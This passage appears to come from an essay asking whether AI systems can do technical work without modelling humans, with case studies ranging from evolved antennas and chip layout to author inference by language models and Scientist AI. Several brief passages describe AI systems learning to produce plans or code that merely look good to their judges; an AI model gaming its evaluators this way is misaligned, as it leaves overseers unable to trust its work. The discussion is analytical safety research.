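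Chen and colleagues also write that they assumed no prior knowledge of the physics, but they rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. That rounding relies on knowledge of mechanics that doesn't apply to every system. A cooling cup of tea, for example, may need only one variable, its temperature. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a similar method that instead assumes the variables change smoothly over time.

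AI-Newton's concepts closely match human ones, which is not surprising, since it builds them from the same measurements and operations that physicists use. The variables from the videos match the usual ones only indirectly. To compare the two, Chen and colleagues trained another network to translate the video variables into angles and speeds, using examples labeled with the correct values. Its error was about 6 degrees for the angle of a single pendulum and about 10 degrees for the angles of the rigid double pendulum.

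Many sets of variables can describe the same motion equally well, and a machine that only has to predict the next frame can use any of them. The flame had no accepted set of variables to translate into. If physicists want variables they can understand, somebody has to choose a set by predicting what a physicist would find clear.

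## Does any branch of engineering have a specification free of people?

A physicist may reject an accurate set of variables because it is hard to understand, but an engineer can use even a very strange-looking part if it does its job, which someone must first specify. In some branches of engineering, the specification lists quantities that instruments can measure, while in others it refers to the people who will attack, maintain or walk on the product.

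### An antenna made of bent wire

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three small satellites that would study the Earth's magnetic field. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmitting frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receiving frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
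| Standing wave ratio (1 means that no signal reflects back down the cable) | Below 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving |
| Gain between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis | At least 0 dBic, the strength of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions |
| Mass | Below 165 grams |
| Height and diameter | Below 15.24 centimeters each |

Even this list reflects human choices. The size limit is exactly 6 inches, and both frequencies lie in bands that governments have agreed to use for space research. But a designer can meet the requirements without knowing where they came from.

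The researchers left most of the design to an evolutionary algorithm. It described each antenna as a short program with commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". The program drew one arm, and the algorithm added three copies of it at quarter turns. A simulator then calculated how each of 200 antennas would perform, and the algorithm altered and recombined the better ones to make the next generation. It tried to minimize

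score = reflection × gain penalty × outlier penalty.

The reflection term multiplies the two standing wave ratios, counting anything below 1.1 as 1.1, so its lowest value is 1.21. The gain penalty starts at 1, and the algorithm adds a tenth of any shortfall below 0.5 dBic in each of the many directions it checks. The target is 0.5 instead of 0 to leave room for simulation errors. The outlier penalty also starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for each direction in which the gain is below about 0 dBic. An antenna that is perfect except for a gain of −1 dBic in one direction scores 1.21 × 1.15 × 1.1 ≈ 1.53. Because nobody can bend wire perfectly, the algorithm scores each design several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and keeps the worst result.

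The best antenna looked like a crumpled paper clip, and Lohn and colleagues thought experts would probably not have come up with it. It met the gain requirement in a test chamber, but the measured reflection was slightly too high, which they attributed to the test equipment. The algorithm that designed it used no information about what anyone believes or wants.

But the requirements did not fully capture what the mission's managers wanted. The managers had also issued a "desired" gain pattern, with 2 dBic at 80 degrees and 4 dBic at 90, which the algorithm's score did not include. A team at New Mexico State University, which had the contract for the antennas, designed a conventional one to suit the desired pattern. It did not strictly meet the required pattern, but the managers accepted it. A solver given only the official requirements would have rejected a design that the managers found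 acceptable.

The requirements also changed while the evolved antennas were in flight tests, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The satellites were now going into a lower orbit, where they would also need some gain close to the antenna's axis, and the first design had very little there. The researchers made small changes to the algorithms and had new antennas within about a month. One of these flew when the satellites launched in March 2006. People had to notice the new requirements and update the score, but the algorithm could then do the rest as before.

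### Chip layout

Chip designers face a similar problem on a much larger scale. They have to arrange large blocks, such as memory, and millions of small components on a piece of silicon so that the wires between them are short and fit in the available space. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a neural network that learned to place the large blocks one at a time. After each complete layout, the network received a score based on

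cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where the weights λ and γ determine how much crowded wiring and crowded components count. The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points and adding its width to its height. If three connected points are at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

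Engineers use this cost as a stand-in for what they want, which is for signals to arrive on time and the chip to use little power. Calculating those for every layout the network tries would take far too long. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, reported that among good layouts, a lower cost was only weakly related to better timing and power. The group also found that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and keeps fewer of the harmful ones as it runs, often reached a lower cost than Google's network.

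Google's researchers replied that the group had used much less computing power and had not first trained the network on other chips. They also pointed out that Google had used the method's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. That use is good evidence that the layouts work, but not that another method would have done worse.

The dispute is entirely about matter and computation. If the cost function is a poor guide to timing, engineers can improve it by studying circuits, without having to model people. They need to know about people only when deciding how much speed to trade for longer battery life, because that depends on what buyers will prefer.

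### Cryptography without a human attacker

A code has to withstand spies and thieves, but cryptographers represent these attackers as any computation that takes fewer than a set number of steps. The attackers' motives and training therefore make no difference. If the best attack on a scheme takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would need roughly 11 trillion years to complete it.

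This also lets cryptographers measure progress in breaking codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. A researcher found the attack with the company's Mythos Preview model, and it cuts HAWK's "effective keysize" in half. Halving a strength of 128 bits would leave an attacker 2⁶⁴ steps, which the same imaginary machine could finish in about 18 seconds.

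The definition works only if keys are random. When people choose their own passwords, an attacker who tries likely choices, such as pets' names, will succeed more often than calculated. Someone also has to choose the constants in a standard, and the people who use it have to decide whether to trust that choice.

### The seeds behind the curves

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, for digital signatures. For each curve, a procedure turned a 160-bit number called a seed into the constant b. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected that the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve that only it could break.

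*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) treats this suspicion as part of the problem. An authority proposes a curve with supporting data, such as a seed, and a function A determines whether the public will accept them. A dishonest authority needs a curve that it can break and that passes A. Anyone judging how well a standard protects against such an authority therefore has to model what the public will accept.

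People looking for the origin of the seeds relied on a model of one person, Jerry Solinas, who had produced them at the NSA. He recalled that they came from a joke phrase he had put through SHA-1, a function that scrambles text into a 160-bit number. One account gave the phrase as something like "Jerry deserves a raise." In 2023 cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward for the original text. Solinas, who had died earlier that year, had tried every similar phrase he could think of. Valsorda advised searchers to try English phrases that mentioned Solinas and perhaps a colleague, probably followed by a counter.

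In October 2026 an internal version of Claude found a different answer in less than half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an Anthropic employee asked where the seeds came from without giving a hint. Claude set the joke phrase aside and supposed that the original program had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator. It compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds.

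One of them, lrand48, produces numbers below 2³¹, which always begin with 0 when written as 32 bits. A seed has five blocks of 32 bits, so the chance that all five begin with 0 in a truly random seed is 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32. All five begin with 0 in four of the ten NIST seeds. If the seeds were truly random, the chance of finding at least four like this would be about 1 in 5,810.

The other seeds were harder to trace because their program had kept only a small part of each number it generated. Claude used a technique called lattice reduction to reconstruct the generator's internal state from these fragments, then ran the generator backward to its starting values, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

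In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result by rewriting the procedure. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the generator starts from the time 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997. The program takes 20 bytes at a time and tests whether they give a suitable curve, and the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed.

This makes a backdoor much less plausible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or about 2²⁶. An official who could choose any starting time in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates would therefore have had about 2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰ options. The best-known theory of how the NSA might have planted a weak curve required 2⁷⁰. But nobody has found out why the program passed over about half of the suitable seeds, and Infobae reports that the origin of one little-used curve's seed is still unknown.

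Claude's search also began with a guess about people, that a programmer in the 1990s would use a generator that came with the computer. This is a much simpler human model than one of Solinas's sense of humor, and it left only a few possibilities to test. Claude was also investigating history, whereas forging a signature requires solving a problem about the curve itself, and knowing who chose the seed doesn't help.

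### Software that a maintainer would accept

Some programming tasks have specifications as clear as the antenna's. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task is to write a replacement for part of a Python library that compares networks. The new code has to meet two conditions that a program can check: it must give the same answers as the old code, and it must run at least 5,000 times faster on a hidden set of networks with 300 nodes each.

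Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, built its own benchmark around a human judgment. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test of whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, would merge the AI's code. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what would be acceptable. The code has to work correctly, follow the project's conventions, include useful tests and avoid unrelated changes. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

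When the second version came out in October 2026, the best model scored 45.5 percent. In November Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. Cognition says models have trouble inferring what users intend and respecting unstated constraints. But the tasks also involve large changes to large programs, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from understanding people.

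An earlier comparison isolates the human judgment better. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code that AI agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025 and that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on the agents' ability, because they had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would.

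An agent can meet some of these unstated expectations without modeling humans. If every function in a project has a lowercase name, the agent can copy the pattern, which is only a human trace. Cognition describes tasks in which the user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in another. The agent can use its knowledge of code to find the second bug, then follow a general rule to fix every copy. That rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance if the user wants the smallest possible change before a release tomorrow.

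It is also unclear whose judgment FrontierCode measures. In 80 percent of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project accepted, and the reviewers often found subtle faults in the accepted versions. The benchmark therefore comes closer to measuring what maintainers would accept after careful thought than what they accept day to day. A system trained on their everyday decisions would learn to satisfy busy maintainers, including by writing code whose faults they tend to miss.

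### A bridge that moved with its walkers

People on a footbridge are part of the moving structure. London's Millennium Bridge opened on June 10, 2000, and between 80,000 and 100,000 people crossed it that day, with up to 2,000 on it at once. The bridge swayed sideways by as much as 7 centimeters, and the authorities closed it two days later.

People take about two steps per second and push slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so each walker's sideways push repeats about once per second. Parts of the bridge naturally swayed at close to that rate. If walkers ignored the motion, their pushes would mostly cancel, and it would take four times as many people to double the sway. But people on a moving deck adjust where they put their feet to keep their balance, and these adjustments tend to push the deck in the direction it is already moving. The deck then sways further,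 so people adjust more and push harder.

The bridge's engineers, at the firm Arup, measured the effect by having people walk across it in controlled tests. On average, each walker pushed with a force of about 300 newtons for every meter per second of the deck's sideways speed. Friction and other forms of damping push the other way. If a bridge's damping supplies 36,000 newtons per meter per second, and we ignore where each person is, 120 walkers cancel it exactly. With 119, a small sway slowly dies away, and with 121 it keeps growing until people stop or hold on to the railings. In one test, the northern span stayed fairly steady until about 160 people were on it, and then a few more made it sway strongly, so a trial with 100 people would have given little warning.

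Researchers still disagree about what the walkers do. In 2005 Steven Strogatz and colleagues published a model in which walkers fall into step with the bridge and so with one another. In 2021 Igor Belykh and colleagues argued that the bridge can start swaying while everyone walks at their own pace, because the walkers' balancing adjustments alone supply enough energy. Walkers may fall into step as a result of the swaying.

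On either account, an engineer needs to know how walkers keep their balance, but not what they believe or want. The 300-newton figure could go into a specification like any other load. Arup left it out because the design rules of the time dealt mainly with vertical forces from walkers, although bridges in Japan and New Zealand had already swayed sideways under crowds. Arup then added 37 dampers that work like a car's shock absorbers and about 50 that use heavy weights on springs. The repairs cost about £5 million, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

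However, somebody had to choose how large a crowd to plan for by predicting how many people would want to see a new bridge on a Saturday in June. That prediction takes a model of humans, though a very simple one.

### Designing a transit system

Designing the transit system in *Thoughts on Human Models* requires a more detailed model of people. The designers have to predict where people will want to go and whether they will take the train or drive, and they have to know what passengers dislike. Suppose one plan gives a typical passenger a 5-minute wait and a 20-minute ride, and another gives an 11-minute wait and a 12-minute ride. The second plan is faster, at 23 minutes instead of 25. But transport planners commonly count a minute of waiting as about two minutes of riding, because passengers find waiting more unpleasant. By that measure, the first plan is better, because it comes to 30 minutes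 and the second comes to 34.

People could estimate which journeys passengers will make and decide how heavily to count waiting time, then give a system only those numbers. The system could draw up routes and timetables without any other information about passengers, much as the evolutionary algorithm worked from a score. The numbers would go out of date, though, because a good new line changes where people live and work.

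Kumar and Garrabrant imagine testing the system on data from an invented city, then from stranger ones, and getting sensible-looking plans with arguments in their favor. They point out that this check could go wrong even if the system had no human model. The developers will probably reject any plan that looks odd and change the system, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose plans merely look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward plans that look good to be weaker than in a system that models its judges, because it acts only when people inspect a plan, not at every step of the system's search.

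### How much of processor design is left?

A single product can combine tasks from the whole range. On the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that technology might be a safe area for AI because it depends little on models of humans. The critic who objected to Davidad's octopus test replied with the example of designing a faster processor. An AI system would need detailed knowledge of today's chip factories and the available tools. It would also need to understand compilers, which turn programmers' code into instructions for the processor, and to discuss trade-offs with its users in English. A fully capable system would also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The critic thought that at best a few extremely narrow parts of this work would be the same in a universe with different builders and different physics.

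This is a convincing objection to Davidad's test, but it groups together several kinds of knowledge. How a factory etches silicon is a fact about matter, and a system can study a compiler without predicting what its human makers think. Negotiating with a supplier is different, because the system has to estimate what the supplier will accept. If the aim is only to avoid human models, not all knowledge of the real world, the slices become considerably larger and could include the circuits, the layout and much of the manufacturing process.

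The participant who had suggested the idea conceded that the loss of performance might be a serious problem, but still thought it was worth testing how much a confined system could do. The value of a system that does only one part of a job depends partly on how long the rest takes. If layout takes 20 weeks of a 100-week project, even a system that does it instantly saves only a fifth of the time. But a better layout can be worth much more than the time saved, because the factory will copy it into every chip it makes.

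## What does reading the scientific literature teach about people?

A program can learn chip layout from a cost function, but to design the rest of a processor it would probably have to read what engineers have written. Most scientific knowledge is in papers, textbooks and manuals that people wrote for other people, so a system that learns from them may also learn about the writers.

*Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, reprints the first page of an ordinary particle physics paper. The physicists fired photons into a tank of liquid hydrogen and looked for short-lived particles that contain a charm quark. The page lists 99 authors from four countries, which shows who works with whom. The team cites its earlier paper for details of the equipment, expecting readers to look them up or take them on trust. The team observed 47 charm events, of which 37 survived all the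 "necessary" cuts. Somebody chose those cuts, and calling them "necessary" is a way to answer a colleague who might question them.

Papers contain other evidence about their authors. An author who writes "may suggest" is less confident than one who writes "shows". Acknowledgements name funders and helpers, and Hardwig's thank William Bugg, a physicist who took part in the charm experiment. Authors who present a new method choose which older method to compare it with, and they may choose one that is easy to beat. Any claim in a paper may also be mistaken or dishonest.

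### Whom to believe

Bugg told Hardwig that the charm experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. The physicists spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and about as long collecting data, then searched more than two million photographs. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and a reader has even less chance of checking it.

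Hardwig argues that a reader who has no evidence for a claim can still be rational to believe it, because the reader may have good reasons to think that the author has evidence. Those reasons concern the author's training, honesty and care, and Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the claim itself. Many philosophers disagree and count testimony as evidence. Even if they are right, the reader's reasons for believing the claim depend on the author's reasons. Researchers are constantly in this position, because they rarely repeat one another's experiments and most citations are appeals to authority.

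The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists what can go wrong when a hearer takes a speaker's word, including lies, errors and ambiguous wording. Paper mills, which sell fabricated research, add the possibility that nobody did the experiment. According to Hardwig, an author's bias matters less to fellow experts, who can test the arguments, than to outsiders, who can only judge the person. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof without assessing its author.

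A reader can sometimes judge an author without modeling a person, by recording how often each laboratory's results hold up, as one might for a batch of thermometers. Such a record is a trace of human behavior. It doesn't help, though, with a new author or with a laboratory that is careful except when it tests its sponsor's drug. To anticipate that exception, the reader has to consider what the people in the laboratory want.

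### What language models infer about authors

A language model learns by predicting the next word, and it can often predict better if it infers who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins with the claim that rutabagas are sentient. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else such an author would believe.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements, A, another believed a different set, B, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements its author believed, without identifying the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text, then used a simple probe to read the author's type from the network's activity halfway through an article. The probe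 was right 98 percent of the time.

This is about as well as anyone could do. Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. An author who believes both will pick five statements in a row from the same set one time in 16 (2 × 1/2⁵), and will then look like an author who believes only that set. A third of the authors believe both sets, so even the best possible guesser would be wrong one time in 48, or about 2 percent. The network also used what it had learned. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for authors who believed A, it wrote as such an author 89 percent of the time.

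However, three bags of statements would have produced the same encyclopedia, so the network did not need a concept of a person. Andreas also describes an experiment with real authors. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. After training, a single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and that unit could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy. This is a narrow model of a person, like the chess network's estimate of a player's skill.

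Scientists express their attitudes less openly, but a network learning to predict their papers is still under the same pressure to model them. Before the KTeV experiment, two groups had published conflicting values for the same quantity. A network that could tell which group had written a paper would better predict the value in it.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested whether language models can identify a paper's author from its title and abstract. They used more than 12,000 papers published after the models' training data ended. For each paper, a model estimated how likely each of five candidates was to be the author. When the other four candidates worked on similar topics, the best model ranked the true author first 42 percent of the time. Twenty researchers who tried five papers each scored 11 percent.

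Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The researchers did worse than that, so comparing the model with them makes it look better than it was. Gloire and Mitra also report the smallest group of candidates that received at least half of the model's confidence. The last column below shows how often a random group of the same size would contain the author.

| Where the other four candidates came from | Average size of the group | Groups that contained the author | Expected by chance |
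|---|---|---|---|
| A large random pool | 1.82 | 84% | 36% |
| Specialists suggested by Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 62% | 39% |
| Specialists suggested by OpenAlex | 2.78 | 52% | 56% |

Gloire and Mitra say that the most closely matched specialists came from OpenAlex, a database of research papers. The model's groups did no better than chance against these specialists. The model therefore seems to have relied mainly on information about who works on what, much like the program that recognized chemists from their molecules. This requires only a crude model of people that leaves out what they believe.

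Psychologists use stories to test for an understanding of belief. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box, someone moves it to a basket while he is away, and the reader is asked where John will look. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 192 such passages, half of them with John present during the move. In 14 of the models, the answers depended reliably on what John could have known. The best models were right 74.5 percent of the time and the average was 56.4 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Larger models generally did better. All 41 were small by current standards and had learned from general text, so the results don't show what a model would learn about belief from science alone.

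### Models that read mainly science

The best-known attempt to train a large language model mainly on science is Galactica, which Meta released in 2022. It learned from 106 billion tokens, of which 83 percent came from 48 million papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). Most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases, and only 1 percent of the tokens came from filtered web pages.

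Galactica solved 20.4 percent of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Google's PaLM, a model over four times as large whose training text was about half social media conversations, solved 8.8 percent. So a model could do better at mathematics with far less conversation in its training data. But Galactica's training data also included worked solutions to school problems, which probably helped. Current models score far higher than both, so these results provide little evidence about difficult research.

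Galactica's training also taught it something about scientists directly. Taylor and colleagues marked every citation with special symbols so that the model could learn to predict which paper an author would cite at a given point. Larger models made better predictions, which came closer to the real pattern of citations. A model could do part of this by matching topics, which takes no knowledge of people. The rest depends on authors' habits, such as citing papers that are already famous.

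Newer models of this kind are much smaller. Gupta (2026) trained one with 1.36 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about a hundredth of Galactica's size, on papers in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. This choice of fields is closer to Hubinger's STEM AI because it leaves out medicine and psychology. *SciLaD* (2025) describes models that learned to fill in missing words in scientific text.

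Nobody seems to have published a false-belief test of a model trained only on science. Such a test would need to probe the model's internal representations as well as its answers, because the answers can understate what it has learned. *Represented but misread* (2026) points out that language models are poor judges of whether a person or an AI wrote a text, even though simple statistics can distinguish the two. A science-only model might represent a good deal about authors and still fail a false-belief test.

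### Removing a subject from the training text

Researchers have begun to remove whole subjects from training text, usually to keep models from learning something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that uses simple rules and a trained classifier to find documents related to biological threats, which the developers then leave out of training. Models trained on the remaining text learned much less about the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

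Other researchers have used medicine as a harmless stand-in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. It found that models can learn from short medical passages inside documents about something else. Deleting every document with such a passage would discard a lot of useful text, so the study removed individual tokens instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology from Wikipedia and tested separately for damage to neighboring subjects, including chemistry and medicine, and to general ones such as history. With strict filtering, the model relearned biology after about 350 steps of retraining.

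*DETER* (2026) reports an even faster recovery. A model with about a billion parameters was trained on text without medicine. After only 100,000 tokens of medical abstracts, roughly the length of a short novel, it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. When the researchers also trained the model to be bad at medicine, recovery took about 2.1 million tokens. If knowledge of people is as easy to acquire, a system that starts without it could pick it up from its users' messages.

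None of these experiments removed knowledge of people from a collection of scientific text, and no published experiment appears to have done so. A good comparison would train three otherwise identical models:

1. The first would read the whole collection.
2. The second would read it without author names, acknowledgements, citations, remarks about other researchers, and papers on psychology, economics and other human subjects.
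3. The third would read it with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed.

Researchers would then give all three models scientific problems whose answers a program or an instrument can check, along with false-belief stories and author-identification tests. If the second model did as well as the third on the scientific problems but much worse on the tests about people, then solving those problems did not require what the researchers had removed.

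Deciding what to remove would be difficult. In the sentence "We suspect that the sample was contaminated", the first three words describe the authors' state of mind, but they also indicate how strong the evidence is. If a filter deletes them, a guess is presented as a fact, and the second model may do worse at science because its data are less accurate. The researchers could replace such phrases with probabilities, but somebody would have to estimate them by judging what the authors meant.

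### Treating claims as evidence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, which keeps the information about authors and uses it. One part of it generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They write that it models "the world itself, not merely human language".

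If a paper claims X, the system records as a fact only that someone wrote X. It then looks for possible causes, such as X being true or the author's intentions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds that each record would include the source, the place of publication and the date, so that the system could learn which sources are reliable. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would count as facts from the start.

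An invented example shows why the author matters. A report says that a new battery survives 1,000 charges. Suppose that 20 percent of such batteries do, and that anyone who tests one that does will say so 90 percent of the time. If the battery fails, an independent laboratory will wrongly report success 5 percent of the time, but the company selling it will do so 60 percent of the time. When the report comes from the laboratory, the probability that it is true is

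0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82 percent.

When it comes from the company, the 0.05 becomes 0.6 and the probability falls to 27 percent. The system could get the 0.6 from the company's record. If the company is new, the system has to consider what companies want.

Scientist AI therefore needs a detailed model of humans. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said it would use the same data as today's leading models, "not just scientific data". Bengio and colleagues wrote in a 2026 paper that the system should be able to predict how others plan and deceive. An ordinary language model also has to infer a good deal about authors, so Scientist AI may not have more information about people than today's models do. But it would have to make its guesses about people's motives explicit.

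Scientist AI is meant to be safe because it has no goals and its training never rewards an answer for its effect on anyone, whereas STEM AI relies on ignorance of people. If this works, the system could predict what an engineer likes but would have no incentive to offer it, which would partly answer Kumar and Garrabrant's worry. Nobody has shown that it works at scale, and the 2026 paper gives only requirements for the program that would sort the records.

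Those who build that program would also face Hardwig's problem. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by Bengio's research organization, LawZero, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. Hardwig opens his essay with almost the same statement, as an example of something he believes without having the evidence. Almost everyone knows it only from other people's reports, so somebody has to decide which reports to treat as fact.

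### Measurements and simulations

A system could avoid relying on authors by learning from instruments or simulations. AlphaFold 2 learned from measured coordinates, and theorem provers that start from axioms don't rely on anyone's claims. A-Lab learned from both papers and experiments in its own furnaces.

Bengio and colleagues give a reason to think that a system could learn much of what it needs from simulations. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on as many games as the rules can generate. The laws of physics are also short compared with the calculations needed to apply them. A system that knew the laws could generate its own practice problems without reading solutions written by people.

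But exact quantum calculations take too much computation for large molecules, so chemists use approximations that work only for certain kinds of problem. A system trained on simulations that use those approximations will also learn their errors. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the system has to discover the laws itself, it may also miss a good theory because it never includes it among the hypotheses it tests. They suggest giving it every theory that scientists have proposed, as hypotheses to test.

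Using theories this way requires much less trust than using reported measurements. A system with enough data can test a theory without knowing who proposed it or why. But to test the charm team's count of 37 events, it would need the original photographs and would still have to trust someone's account of how the cameras were set up.

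## Can people set the problems and judge the answers while the solver knows nothing of them?

A physicist could decide whose account of the cameras to trust and then give the system only the data. Supporters of systems without human models can make the same move throughout science. They can grant that people choose the problems, set the standards and read the results, and reply that all of this can stay with people. As an argument, the reply goes:

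1. People can turn what they want into a problem whose statement and success criterion don't mention people, as *Thoughts on Human Models* requires.
2. A solver can get from that statement to an answer using only facts about the subject.
3. People can judge the answer and decide what to do with it without teaching the solver how they judge.
4. So a solver without a human model can do a field's technical work, as long as people do the rest.

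This supports the middle version of the claim but not the strong version, because the people who pose the problems and judge the answers still use models of humans.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner describes a similar reply that many philosophers and scientists gave at the time. They held that choosing one problem over another comes before the scientific work and is not part of it. Rudner found this fairly persuasive as far as it went, but looked for value judgments in a scientist's acceptance of a hypothesis instead.

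### How sure is sure enough?

By Rudner's reasoning, people should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the hypothesis does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of wrong acceptance. Rejecting it does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost is p × the cost of wrong rejection. Accepting is therefore better when

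p / (1 − p) > cost of wrong acceptance / cost of wrong rejection.

If releasing a poisonous drug and throwing away a good one are equally bad, the drug should be released only if p, the probability that it is good, is above 0.5. If releasing a poisonous drug is 99 times worse, p has to be above 0.99. A solver can apply this rule without a human model once somebody else has chosen the ratio, as with the significance threshold in Levi's reply to Rudner.

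But one number may not be enough, because people can use the same hypothesis in different ways. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a batch of polio vaccine that might be for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose the batch has a 0.97 probability of being free of active virus, and that wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it if it is for children, but only 9 times as bad if it is for monkeys. The doctor needs a probability above 0.99 and should reject the batch, while the vet needs only 0.9 and should accept it. Always applying the stricter standard would waste vaccine that is good enough for monkeys. Choosing one standard for a scientific law is even harder, because a law has far more uses.

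Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. This suits the division of labor well, since the solver can report 0.97 and leave the doctor and the vet to judge how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey admitted that this proposal doesn't look much like science as people practice it. Textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. The proposal also needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, which Jeffrey did not claim to have.

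Rudner had already objected to this proposal in 1953. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 0.97 is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.97, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against the proposal.

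The objection seems less serious for a machine. A program can print 0.97 along with the assumptions behind it, and the doctor can decide whether to rely on them. If other reasonable assumptions give 0.995, the program should print both numbers, because printing only one would determine whether children get the vaccine.

Advisers to governments often have to give a simpler answer. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that they can't avoid value judgments, partly because of how they have to communicate. Suppose a ministry wants either "likely" or "very likely", with the cutoff at 0.9, and the calculations give a probability anywhere from 0.88 to 0.93. Whoever picks the word should consider which mistake would be worse. A person can still make that choice, provided the solver has reported the whole range.

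### Choices that the user never sees

The doctor can weigh only the uncertainties that appear in the report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas argues that researchers also take risks earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. The people who use the results may never hear of those choices.

The dioxin experiments show how much can depend on disputed tissue samples. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumors each time. In 1990 seven pathologists, convened at the paper industry's request, settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules because of the new count.

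Scientists also disagreed about whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a 1 percent rise in cancer, so it could not settle the question. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would help if their mistakes then fell evenly across the groups. But any pathologist would recognize the signs of poisoning in the livers of rats on the higher doses, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

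A solver could often leave such choices open. Suppose 8 of 50 livers clearly have tumors and another 6 are borderline. The solver can report that between 16 and 28 percent have tumors, then carry both figures through the rest of the analysis. Ten choices with two options each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the analysis, which a computer may be able to run in an afternoon. The solver can do all this without modeling humans, and the regulator learns more from it than from a majority vote.

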